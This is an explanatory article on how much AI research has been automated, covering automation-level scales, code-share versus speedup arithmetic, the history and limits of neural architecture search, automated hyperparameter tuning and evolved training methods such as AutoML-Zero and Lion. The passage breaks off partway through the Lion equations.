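# How much of AI research has been done by AI? The record from architecture search to research agents, and what it means for forecasts

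## What counts as AI doing AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. It includes everything from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and training the final model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. Since 2016, AI systems have taken over growing parts of it, first the search for good network designs and now whole experiments. The leading AI companies aim to automate the rest.

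Automating AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. Forecasters who want to know how close that is would like one number for how much AI research AI already does. The published numbers differ widely, mostly because some measure lines of code, some tasks, and some time saved.

### How a company builds a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training starts, developers choose the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. They also choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. During training, thousands of specialized chips pass text through the network, compare its guess at each next word with the actual one, and adjust the weights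 slightly to improve later guesses. For the largest models this can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Staff then train the model further on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming exercises, adjusting its weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Next, they score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. All of these steps use compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI systems.

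Testing every idea in a full-size training run would take too much compute. Researchers instead test ideas on small models, which need a small fraction of the compute, and then try the promising ones on larger models, where they may not work. Chan and colleagues say it is still an open question how far small experiments can replace large ones.

A researcher's week consists largely of experiments. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for its 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described their daily work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which thinking of hypotheses was quick and implementing them was slow. Help with coding speeds up the slow part, so there is good reason to expect a lot from it. But research also depends on choosing good hypotheses, and faster coding doesn't help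 a researcher who is testing the wrong idea.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the chain similarly. An improvement reaches a main model only after somebody has designed it, written an evaluation for it, built the infrastructure to test it at scale, caught the bugs and misbehavior that appear in training, and merged it into the core run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

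### Six phases of the work

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but it is too coarse for studying AI research. One duty it lists for computer research scientists is, roughly, to analyze problems and develop hardware and software solutions, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a finer list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

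Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if the hardest problems came last in its training. Her team lead has to decide whether this idea or a rival one gets next week's chips. She designs a test that trains two small models on the same data in different orders, with equal compute. To build the test, today she would probably have the reordering code written by a coding agent, a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and corrects its own errors over many steps. Running the test means watching both training runs and restarting one when a machine fails. The model that saw the hardest problems last scores two points higher on a math benchmark, and she has to analyze whether the gain is real or luck. Finally, she communicates the result in a memo, and the team lead has to decide whether to try the idea on a large model, which is more expensive.

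Each phase divides further. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large chip clusters, and keeping a model available to the public. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task in two whenever they thought AI would plausibly automate the two parts at very different times. They made especially fine distinctions within work that calls for research taste, such as judging whether a training recipe deserves a larger run. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but "writing code for experiments" would then have appeared under every stage.

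The list came out of a literature review and brainstorming, and its makers call it a first attempt. It describes how people do AI research, and AI systems may not need all the same steps. Agents that can share their working files directly may not need the memo, for example. The phases are still useful because AI does much more in some than in others. When OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by this taxonomy, very little of it was high-level planning.

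### Levels of automation

AI can do none, some or all of a task, so Epoch AI also graded each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the scale in September 2026 for its own index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The grades run from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, compares them to the grades for self-driving cars. The table applies all six grades to one job, finding out why a model's error rate has suddenly jumped during a training run.

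| Level | Division of labor | What happens when the error rate jumps |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1 | AI is an occasional convenience | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | A model drafts a script to plot the logs; she checks it, runs it and makes the diagnosis |
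| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | She names three suspects, an agent tests each one, and she works out what the results mean together |
| AL4 | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks an agent to find the cause and fix it, then approves the repair it proposes |
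| AL5 | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the jump, repairs the fault and resumes the run before anyone has looked |

Most of the disagreement about current systems concerns the step from AL3 to AL4. At AL3, the engineer keeps track of the problem herself and uses the agent to carry out her instructions quickly. At AL4, the agent keeps track of the problem, and the engineer only makes the request, gives some guidance and judges the result. The line is blurry in practice because it is unclear how many corrections she can make before she is directing the work again, and Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are quite subjective.

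A level also applies to a task, not to an AI system. The same agent may work at AL4 when it looks for bugs and at AL1 when the team is choosing what to study next.

### Output, tasks and speed

Output share is the fraction of some product, nearly always code, that AI wrote. It depends on whether the count includes all the code anyone generated or only the code engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. Task share is the fraction of the work that AI does at or above a chosen level, so it depends on which tasks are listed, how they are weighted and the level chosen. Speedup is how much faster the same work gets done with AI.

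Anthropic's recent figures show how much the three can differ. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Chan and colleagues compare that figure with the 26% of R&D work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision in August. The company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That last figure compares two dates, so it does not by itself show how much of the gain came from AI.

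AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up the work only modestly. An engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 20 of them coding and the other 20 on meetings, planning, reading results and waiting for experiments. If she starts using an agent that writes 90% of her lines, her coding might become only three times faster, because she still has to explain what she wants and read and repair what comes back, and because the last tenth of the lines may well be the hardest. Her coding then takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, while her other work still takes 20 hours. The same week's work now takes about 26.7 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.5 times.

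That division doesn't use the 90%. The answer would be the same if the agent had written half of her lines and still made coding three times faster. It depends on how much of the week coding took up, how much faster it became, and how much the remaining work holds her back. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses similar quantities to model AI's effect on any research field: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

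Further improvements to the agent save her less and less time. If it makes coding three times faster again, her week's work takes about 22 hours, a total speedup of 1.8. If coding took no time, her speedup would be 2, and it could go higher only if she changed how she works, perhaps by testing ten variants where she used to reason her way to one. New work can also reduce the gain. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical staff at the company half of their working week. Five extra hours of checking would reduce the engineer's speedup from 1.5 to about 1.3.

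Counting lines per engineer does not solve the problem. If the engineer spends the 13 hours she saved on more coding, she produces three times as much code as before. But if every project still needs as much planning and analysis as before, she finishes no more projects. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research. He still estimates that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that researchers there became more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives a reason to doubt this condition. Its author guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

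The engineer's 1.5 is an example of researcher uplift, the factor by which she would have to speed up all her work to match the help she gets from AI. Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. It can be lower than the uplift because a training run takes just as long when the engineer works faster. If a project needs 30 days of staff work followed by a 30-day training run, an uplift of 1.5 cuts the staff work to 20 days and the whole project from 60 days to 50, a speedup of 1.2.

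### Three periods since 2016

Automated search came first. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose architectures for others. The automated search for good network architectures, called neural architecture search, soon became a busy research field. Programs for tuning hyperparameters are older. On the scale above, these systems came close to AL5 because they could run unattended for days, but only on one narrow part of the design phase. People defined the options to search, wrote the code and decided what to do with the best result.

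In 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a code completion tool that uses an OpenAI language model to suggest the next lines as a programmer types. This was AL1 or AL2 work, much less independent than architecture search, but it applied to far more of an engineer's daily work.

In 2024, developers began to put language models in a loop with a file system and a command line, so that a model could take on a task, run its own code, read the error messages and try again. These were the first widely used coding agents, and they made AL3 and later AL4 possible in several phases at once. Their effect on output came a little later. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, when engineers were using models for code completion. Anthropic dates the rise to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer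 to copy and paste.

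## How did neural architecture search work, and were its designs used?

Every architecture search has three parts: a search space, a search strategy and a scoring method. People define the search space, which is the set of designs the program may consider. The strategy determines which design the program tries next. The scoring method estimates how good that design is, most simply by training it and testing it on data it has not seen. Programs that tune hyperparameters have the same three parts, and *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats architecture search as a special case of tuning.

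### The first large search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Their networks were convolutional: each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image to detect patterns. For each layer, the search chose a filter height and a filter width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and the number of filters, which could be 24, 36, 48 or 64. That makes 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ versions, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

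A small second neural network, called the controller, made these choices one at a time, and each choice affected the probabilities of the next. When the controller had finished a design, the program built that network and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images. The program then measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images, cubed it to get a reward, and adjusted the controller's weights to make designs with high rewards more likely.

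That last step needs a special rule, because no formula connects the controller's weights to the accuracy of a network that it has merely described. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it tries. The rule estimates the direction in which to move the controller's weights, θ, as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

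Here *m* is the number of designs in a batch, *T* is the number of choices in each design, and *P* is the probability that the controller gave to choice *a* at step *t*. *R* is the reward for design *k*, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. Suppose the average is 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, and a new design's reward is 0.80, or about 93%. The bracket is then +0.07, and the update makes every choice in that design a little more likely. If the reward is 0.66 instead, the update makes those choices a little less likely. The rule doesn't separate the choices that helped from those that didn't, so the controller needs thousands of designs before the good choices stand out.

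Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, and the controller generated 12,800 designs in total. They then tuned the best design's learning rate and a few other settings. Their strongest search produced a 39-layer network with an error rate of 4.47%. They added 40 filters to every layer of that design, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%, their headline result. This narrowly beat the 3.74% of one version of DenseNet, a human-designed network, but another version had already reached 3.46%.

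They also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of an older kind of language model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, a model using the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0. The controller tried about 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells.

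Accounts differ on how long the search ran. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) says the 800 GPUs ran for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, or half as much compute. Either way, few groups outside a large company could have repeated the search.

### How the cost fell

Zoph and colleagues first made the search space smaller. Designers of image networks usually repeat one module many times, so the team fixed the overall layout by hand and let the controller design only two modules, called cells. One cell keeps the size of the image and the other halves it. The controller built both from a set of 13 operations common in published networks. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days, although faster chips account for part of the saving. The team called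 the result NASNet.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched the same space in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, but replaced the controller with evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one with a single random change, trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. After training 20,000 networks over about seven days on 450 GPUs, the program had produced a family of designs named AmoebaNet. Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two methods ended at similar accuracy.

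Most of this computing went into training each network from scratch, only to measure it once and discard its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this with a method called ENAS. They represented the search space as one large graph of operations and connections, with each design a part of the graph. Designs that used the same operation shared its weights. The program alternated between training these shared weights and training the controller, and could score a new design almost at once because the weights already existed. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU. By Pham and colleagues' count, NASNet had needed 450 GPUs for three to four days, over 1,000 times as much GPU time.

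Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without a controller. At each connection in a cell, they replaced the choice of one operation with a weighted mixture of all of them:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Each α is an adjustable number, and the fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. A connection might begin with equal shares and end with 70% of one operation, 20% of another and 10% of a third. Because the shares change smoothly with α, the program can calculate how a small change in each α would affect the error, so it can improve the design by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's weights.

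Ideally, the search would find the α values that give the lowest error on held-back data after the network's weights have been fully trained for those values. Doing that exactly would require a complete training run for every small change to the design. DARTS instead alternates between adjusting the α values and the weights, one step at a time. At the end, it keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

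| Search | Strategy | Search cost in GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | Reinforcement learning, whole network | 22,400 (or half that) | 3.65% |
| NASNet, 2017 | Reinforcement learning, cells only | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B, 2018 | Evolution, cells only | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, 2018 | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | under 0.7 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | Gradient descent on a mixture | 5 | 2.76% |

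The chips differed, so the compute figures are only roughly comparable. The low figures also understate the compute needed in practice. Li and Talwalkar point out that the results of these methods depend on the random starting point, so users have to run several searches and pick the best. When Liu and colleagues ran ENAS that way, it took 6 GPU-days.

### Where the designs went

The searched cells also did well on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes of photograph. NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy, which equaled the best unpublished human design and beat the best published one by 1.2 points with 28% less computation. A scaled-up AmoebaNet then reached 83.9%. Other researchers applied the networks to practical tasks. For example, *Material Recognition for Automated Progress Monitoring using Deep Learning Methods* (2020) tested the small version of NASNet on recognizing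 materials at building sites.

But the cells had many parallel branches, which slowed the finished networks. According to *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), critics therefore considered even the later, trimmed versions of the NASNet search space bloated. The designs that became popular came from searches that accounted for computation or running time as well as accuracy, and people did more of the work on those designs.

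MobileNetV3, a Google network for phones, combined automated search with hand design. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), its larger version started from a network that an earlier search had built from blocks people invented for previous phone networks. A second algorithm trimmed it layer by layer. The engineers then noticed that the first and last layers were slow and redesigned them by hand. Reworking the last layers saved 7 milliseconds, 11% of the running time, with almost no loss of accuracy. The searches could not have found this change because it lay outside the search space. The finished network scored 75.2% on ImageNet and took 51 milliseconds per image on a Pixel phone, compared with 72.0% and 64 milliseconds for its predecessor.

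In EfficientNet, another Google family of networks, the search designed only the smallest member, B0. It rewarded accuracy and low computation, according to *EfficientNet* (2019). People worked out a fixed rule that produced the other seven. Each step multiplies the network's depth by 1.2, its width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15, which roughly doubles the computation. The family runs from 5.3 million weights to 66 million, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook-style survey. Searching around a large model directly might have given better results, but it would have taken too much computation.

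Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the transformer without a search and published it in June 2017, a month before the NASNet paper. It is the most important architecture of the period and has dominated language modeling ever since. None of the searches then running could have produced it, because they could only combine convolutions, pooling and the parts of recurrent cells, and the transformer relies on attention, an operation that lets each word draw information from all the others.

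Researchers later tried to improve the transformer through architecture search. The Evolved Transformer was the pioneering attempt, according to *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022). Its evolutionary search ran on 200 of Google's own AI chips and cost as much as \$150,000. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a DARTS-style search that cost about \$1,250 and did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

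Primer, a Google project, was the most ambitious of these searches. Its program could rewrite the transformer's calculations step by step, which gave it a more open space to search. *Primer* (2021) reports that 78% of random programs as long as a transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the researchers had to start the evolution from copies of the transformer. The search refined that human design, and the main changes it found were small: squaring the output of one standard function and adding a light convolution inside the attention layers.

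### Random search does nearly as well

A search strategy is only worth its complexity if it beats drawing designs at random from the same space. Zoph and Le's method did so in 2016. In the NASNet space, reinforcement learning beat random search by more than one percentage point, though Zoph and colleagues conceded that the gap was smaller than in 2016 and that random search was hard to beat. The teams that developed methods that needed less compute made the comparison less carefully. Pham and colleagues evaluated one random design per benchmark, and Liu and colleagues evaluated 8 on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

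Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and stopped weak candidates early, so it could try more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and 700 on CIFAR-10. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Combining random search with shared weights lowered the perplexity to 55.5, better than both ENAS and DARTS, although a repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5. On CIFAR-10 the combination averaged 2.85% error, close to the 2.76% for DARTS. A human-designed recurrent network with an improved output layer beat all of these methods on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 54.4.

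They also examined 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018. None supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most of the published figures came from a single run, so an algorithm could appear better just because of a lucky random seed.

Random search is still automated search, since a computer tries hundreds of designs and keeps the best. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) instead compared eight search methods with the average random design, with no selection, on five image datasets. Both sides got the same training. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs were worse than the random ones, and the largest improvement was under 3%.

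The common search spaces contain hardly any bad designs. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, training the same networks from a different random start changed their scores by 0.13 points on average. That was enough to change the ranking substantially, so much of the apparent advantage of higher-scoring designs was probably noise.

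These results count against the search algorithms, but they don't show that search is useless in general, because they cover only fast methods in spaces that experts had already filled with good options. The Primer researchers defended their own work on this basis, arguing that random search has little chance where most random programs fail within minutes. Their defense is also supported by Real and colleagues, who ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions and found that random search did worst. Li and Talwalkar object that such comparisons make random search train every candidate in full, when early stopping would make it far more efficient.

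Researchers in the field also responded by creating shared benchmarks. Someone trains every network in a fixed space once and publishes the scores, so a search program can look up results instead of training networks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes these benchmarks as an answer to high costs and to results that were hard to reproduce. A small group can use them to repeat a search hundreds of times and report how much the results vary. However, the search cannot find a better architecture than those already in the table, so the benchmarks can show which algorithm searches well but not whether searching is worth the effort.

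### How much was the human contribution?

On CIFAR-10, the training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained random designs from the DARTS space with a plain recipe and then with every trick in use at the time, such as longer training and automatic distortion of the images. The tricks raised accuracy by over 3 percentage points, while the best gain from any search method on the same dataset was 0.69 points. With the tricks, the best of just eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record.

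NASNet's own results include a similar comparison. The same small design had an error of 3.41% with ordinary training and 2.65% with cutout, a technique that blanks out a square of each training image. The other cell-based searches in the table above also used cutout, while Zoph and Le's 2016 network did not, so part of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 did not come from architecture.

The search space also matters. Yang and colleagues replaced the DARTS set of operations with a deliberately worse one, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout around the operations accounted for most of the performance. In object detection, *MobileDets* (2020) reports that a search among older building blocks gained 1.6 points over a handcrafted network, and that adding new kinds of block to the search space gained another 1.6.

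It would be wrong to use these figures to put a single percentage on the machine's share of the improvement. They come from different tasks, and good search spaces are partly the result of earlier searches that showed what worked. But in the best-studied cases, most of the measurable improvement came from decisions people made before the search began or after it ended.

### Language models as designers

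More recently, researchers have used language models to write the code for new architectures, so the search isn't limited to a predefined set of options. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ASI-ARCH, and applied it to linear attention, a family of substitutes for the transformer's attention. The compute needed for linear attention grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

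One part of ASI-ARCH proposes a change to an earlier design and writes the code. Another trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyzes the results and stores the findings for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of these models beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained the top five at 1.3 billion weights. All of this took about 20,000 GPU-hours (roughly 830 GPU-days), less than the NASNet search.

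The best design scored an average of 0.97 points above DeltaNet across 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, a strong human-designed competitor, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues describe the work as a shift from automated optimization to automated innovation, and the system did carry out the whole cycle from idea to analysis.

The five finalists gained 0.77 points on average on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues see the second figure as proof that the gains are real, but it also suggests that more than half of the improvement was specific to the tests used for selection. One finalist beat DeltaNet by 0.07 points and lost to Mamba2. The models are also small, so these runs can't show whether the designs would help in a commercial model.

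The system also drew on human research. The researchers gave it a digest of about 100 papers on linear attention. When a language model traced the origin of each design idea, it attributed 51.7% of the ideas to that literature, and 48.6% among the 105 best designs. It attributed the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments or to new ideas. A language model also supplied a third of the score that guided the search by rating qualities such as novelty and elegance, so the search partly favored designs that another model rated highly.

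Genesys, from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College, covered language model architectures more broadly. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) had models propose designs, criticize them and write the code, then tested the designs that passed at increasing sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights. The system produced 1,162 designs, and the best beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. Much of the success came from genetic programming, an older method that applies a form of evolution to code. Using it to assemble designs from parts raised the rate of usable designs by about 86 percentage points over prompting the model for a complete design.

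## What did automated tuning and machine-discovered training methods contribute?

A good architecture can still fail if its hyperparameters are wrong. The network barely improves if the learning rate is too low, and its performance swings wildly or collapses if the rate is too high. Developers usually have to train a network with a setting to find out how good it is. Automated tuning handles this trial and error. More ambitious research uses search to invent the training method itself.

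### Choosing the next trial

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter, so six hyperparameters with five values each require 15,625 trials. Random search draws each combination independently, which helps when only some of the hyperparameters matter. With two hyperparameters, a 25-trial grid tests five values of each, while 25 random trials test 25 values of each.

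Neither method learns from its earlier trials. Bayesian optimization does, by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untested setting *x* it supplies a predicted score, μ(*x*), and a standard deviation, σ(*x*), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Google's tuning service, Vizier, then tries the setting with the highest value of

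$$\mu(x)+1.8\,\sigma(x)$$

as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*.

Suppose a developer has trained a small image network at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.1, and its accuracy was 86%, 91% and 70%. The model might make these predictions for three other rates:

| Learning rate | Predicted accuracy | Standard deviation | Prediction + 1.8 × deviation |
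|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 89.5 | 1.2 | 91.7 |
| 0.002 | 91.2 | 0.5 | 92.1 |
| 0.01 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 92.4 |

The program tries 0.01 next, even though it predicts a better result for 0.002, because 0.01 is far from any tested rate and could do much better than predicted. If the trial gives 89%, the uncertainty at 0.01 almost disappears, its value falls to about 89, and the program tries 0.002 next. By itself, this rule would waste many early trials on extreme settings, where the uncertainty is greatest, so Vizier at first considers only settings fairly close to those it has already tried.

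### AlphaGo and Vizier

DeepMind used Bayesian optimization to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team first tried a grid search, changing one hyperparameter at a time. Measuring a single setting took 1,000 games, or about 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six hyperparameters this way would have taken 8.3 days, and testing every combination would have taken about 12 years. With Bayesian optimization, the team played only 50 games per setting. This raised the random error in each win rate from about 1.6 percentage points to 7, but the statistical model allowed for the noise.

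Each tuned version played against the same version with its old settings, so a win rate of 50% would have meant no gain. In two rounds of design before the Lee match, tuning raised the rate to 63.2% and 64.4%. The team passed the settings on to the next version each time, so the gains accumulated. The paper's headline figure is 66.5%, which according to the abstract came from tuning the latest version before the match. In the detailed results, however, that figure is for a tuned formula for dividing up thinking time, compared with a fixed 30 seconds per move.

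The best settings for AlphaGo were very different from the ones people had chosen by hand. Some hyperparameters also depended on each other, so nobody could have found the best values by adjusting them one at a time. The results affected the program's design too. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by playing out quick games to the end. As the versions improved, tuning gave increasing weight to the network, and the team eventually dropped the quick games. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also used Bayesian optimization, and AlphaZero reused the same settings, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

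This kind of tuning became routine at Google. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a service that suggests settings and collects the results. It can also predict a trial's final score from the first part of its training, and stop the trial if it is unlikely to beat the best so far. On deep neural networks, stopping trials this way gave similar results with about 50% fewer CPU-hours. One research project on recurrent networks used Vizier for millions of trials, each training a separate model.

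Vizier had thousands of monthly users at Google by 2022, according to *Open Source Vizier* (2022), and Song and colleagues report that it had tuned more than 70 million objectives. These figures include work outside AI, such as choosing font sizes for web pages and, in one case, improving a chocolate chip cookie recipe. They show how widely people used Vizier, but they don't show how much it sped up AI research.

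### Tuning during training

Bayesian optimization is slow when each trial takes days, because later trials depend on earlier results. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) fitted the whole search into the time of one training run. In its game experiments, between 10 and 80 networks trained side by side with different settings. At intervals, a network in the bottom 20% would copy the weights and settings of one in the top 20%, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training. The settings could therefore change during training, which often works better than keeping them fixed.

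Compared with random search using the same number of networks, the method raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance in a set of 3D environments, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II, scores rose only from 36% to 39%. For English-to-German translation, the comparison was with settings that people had already tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimization. The BLEU translation score rose only from 22.30 to 22.65, and the learning rates the method found closely resembled the hand-tuned ones. In a case like this, automated tuning seems to save labor more than it improves the model.

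*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) turned population-based training into a general system and used it to train WaveNet, a model that generates speech. The self-driving car company Waymo used the method for a network that detects pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Yu-hsin Chen, 2019) reports 24% fewer false detections than with hand tuning, and half the computing of random search. But the method favored networks that did well early, and could discard settings that would have worked better later. Waymo's engineers reduced this problem by having networks compete only within separate groups. They also had to build a fast, realistic test first, since the method could only improve what they measured.

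### When only one full run is affordable

Developers of a very large language model can usually afford only one full training run, so they tune the settings on a small model and use them for the large one.

Copying the settings directly often fails. In one simple network, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the width, the number of units per layer, grew from 256 to 8,192, according to *Tensor Programs V* (2022). The best rate for the smallest network gave very poor results in the largest. The paper's solution is to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that each layer changes by about the same amount at any width. For the middle layers of a network trained with Adam, a popular training method, the learning rate becomes

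$$\eta_n=\eta_0\,\frac{n_0}{n}$$

where η₀ is the best rate for a small model of width *n*₀, and *n* is the width of the large one. A rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096.

The researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training. The rule doesn't cover settings that stop a model from memorizing its data, and only experiments, not theory, support using it across different depths and batch sizes. Automated search can still find the settings for the small model, but applying them to the large model relies on a rule that people derived mathematically.

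### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

Tuning leaves the training method unchanged. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project, tried to evolve the whole method from basic mathematics. It represented each algorithm as a program with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. All three parts started empty, and the search could fill them from a set of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and multiplying a vector by a number. The set excluded derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

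The search used the same evolutionary method as AmoebaNet, copying good programs with random changes. A change could insert or delete an instruction, change one of its inputs, or rewrite a whole part of the program. (In AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, language models propose the changes instead.) The programs had to tell apart two classes of tiny, simplified images, a task so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

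The first successful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Later ones learned their weights by gradient descent, and the search also rediscovered two-layer neural networks. It found a way of adding noise that keeps a network from memorizing examples when training data is scarce, and programs that lower the learning rate over time when training is limited to a few steps.

In the search space of *AutoML-Zero*, a working program could be as rare as one in a trillion, whereas almost any design in the usual architecture spaces was good. Evolution was tens of thousands of times faster than random search there, but researchers already knew the techniques it found. Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, called the work preliminary and said they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

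### Lion

A later Google team searched only for an optimizer, the rule that uses the gradient to change the weights. (The gradient measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight.) Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started the evolution from AdamW, a version of Adam that most developers were using. The result was Lion, which updates each weight *w* as follows:

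$$c_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t$$

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t=0.99\,m_{t-1}+0.01\,g_t$$

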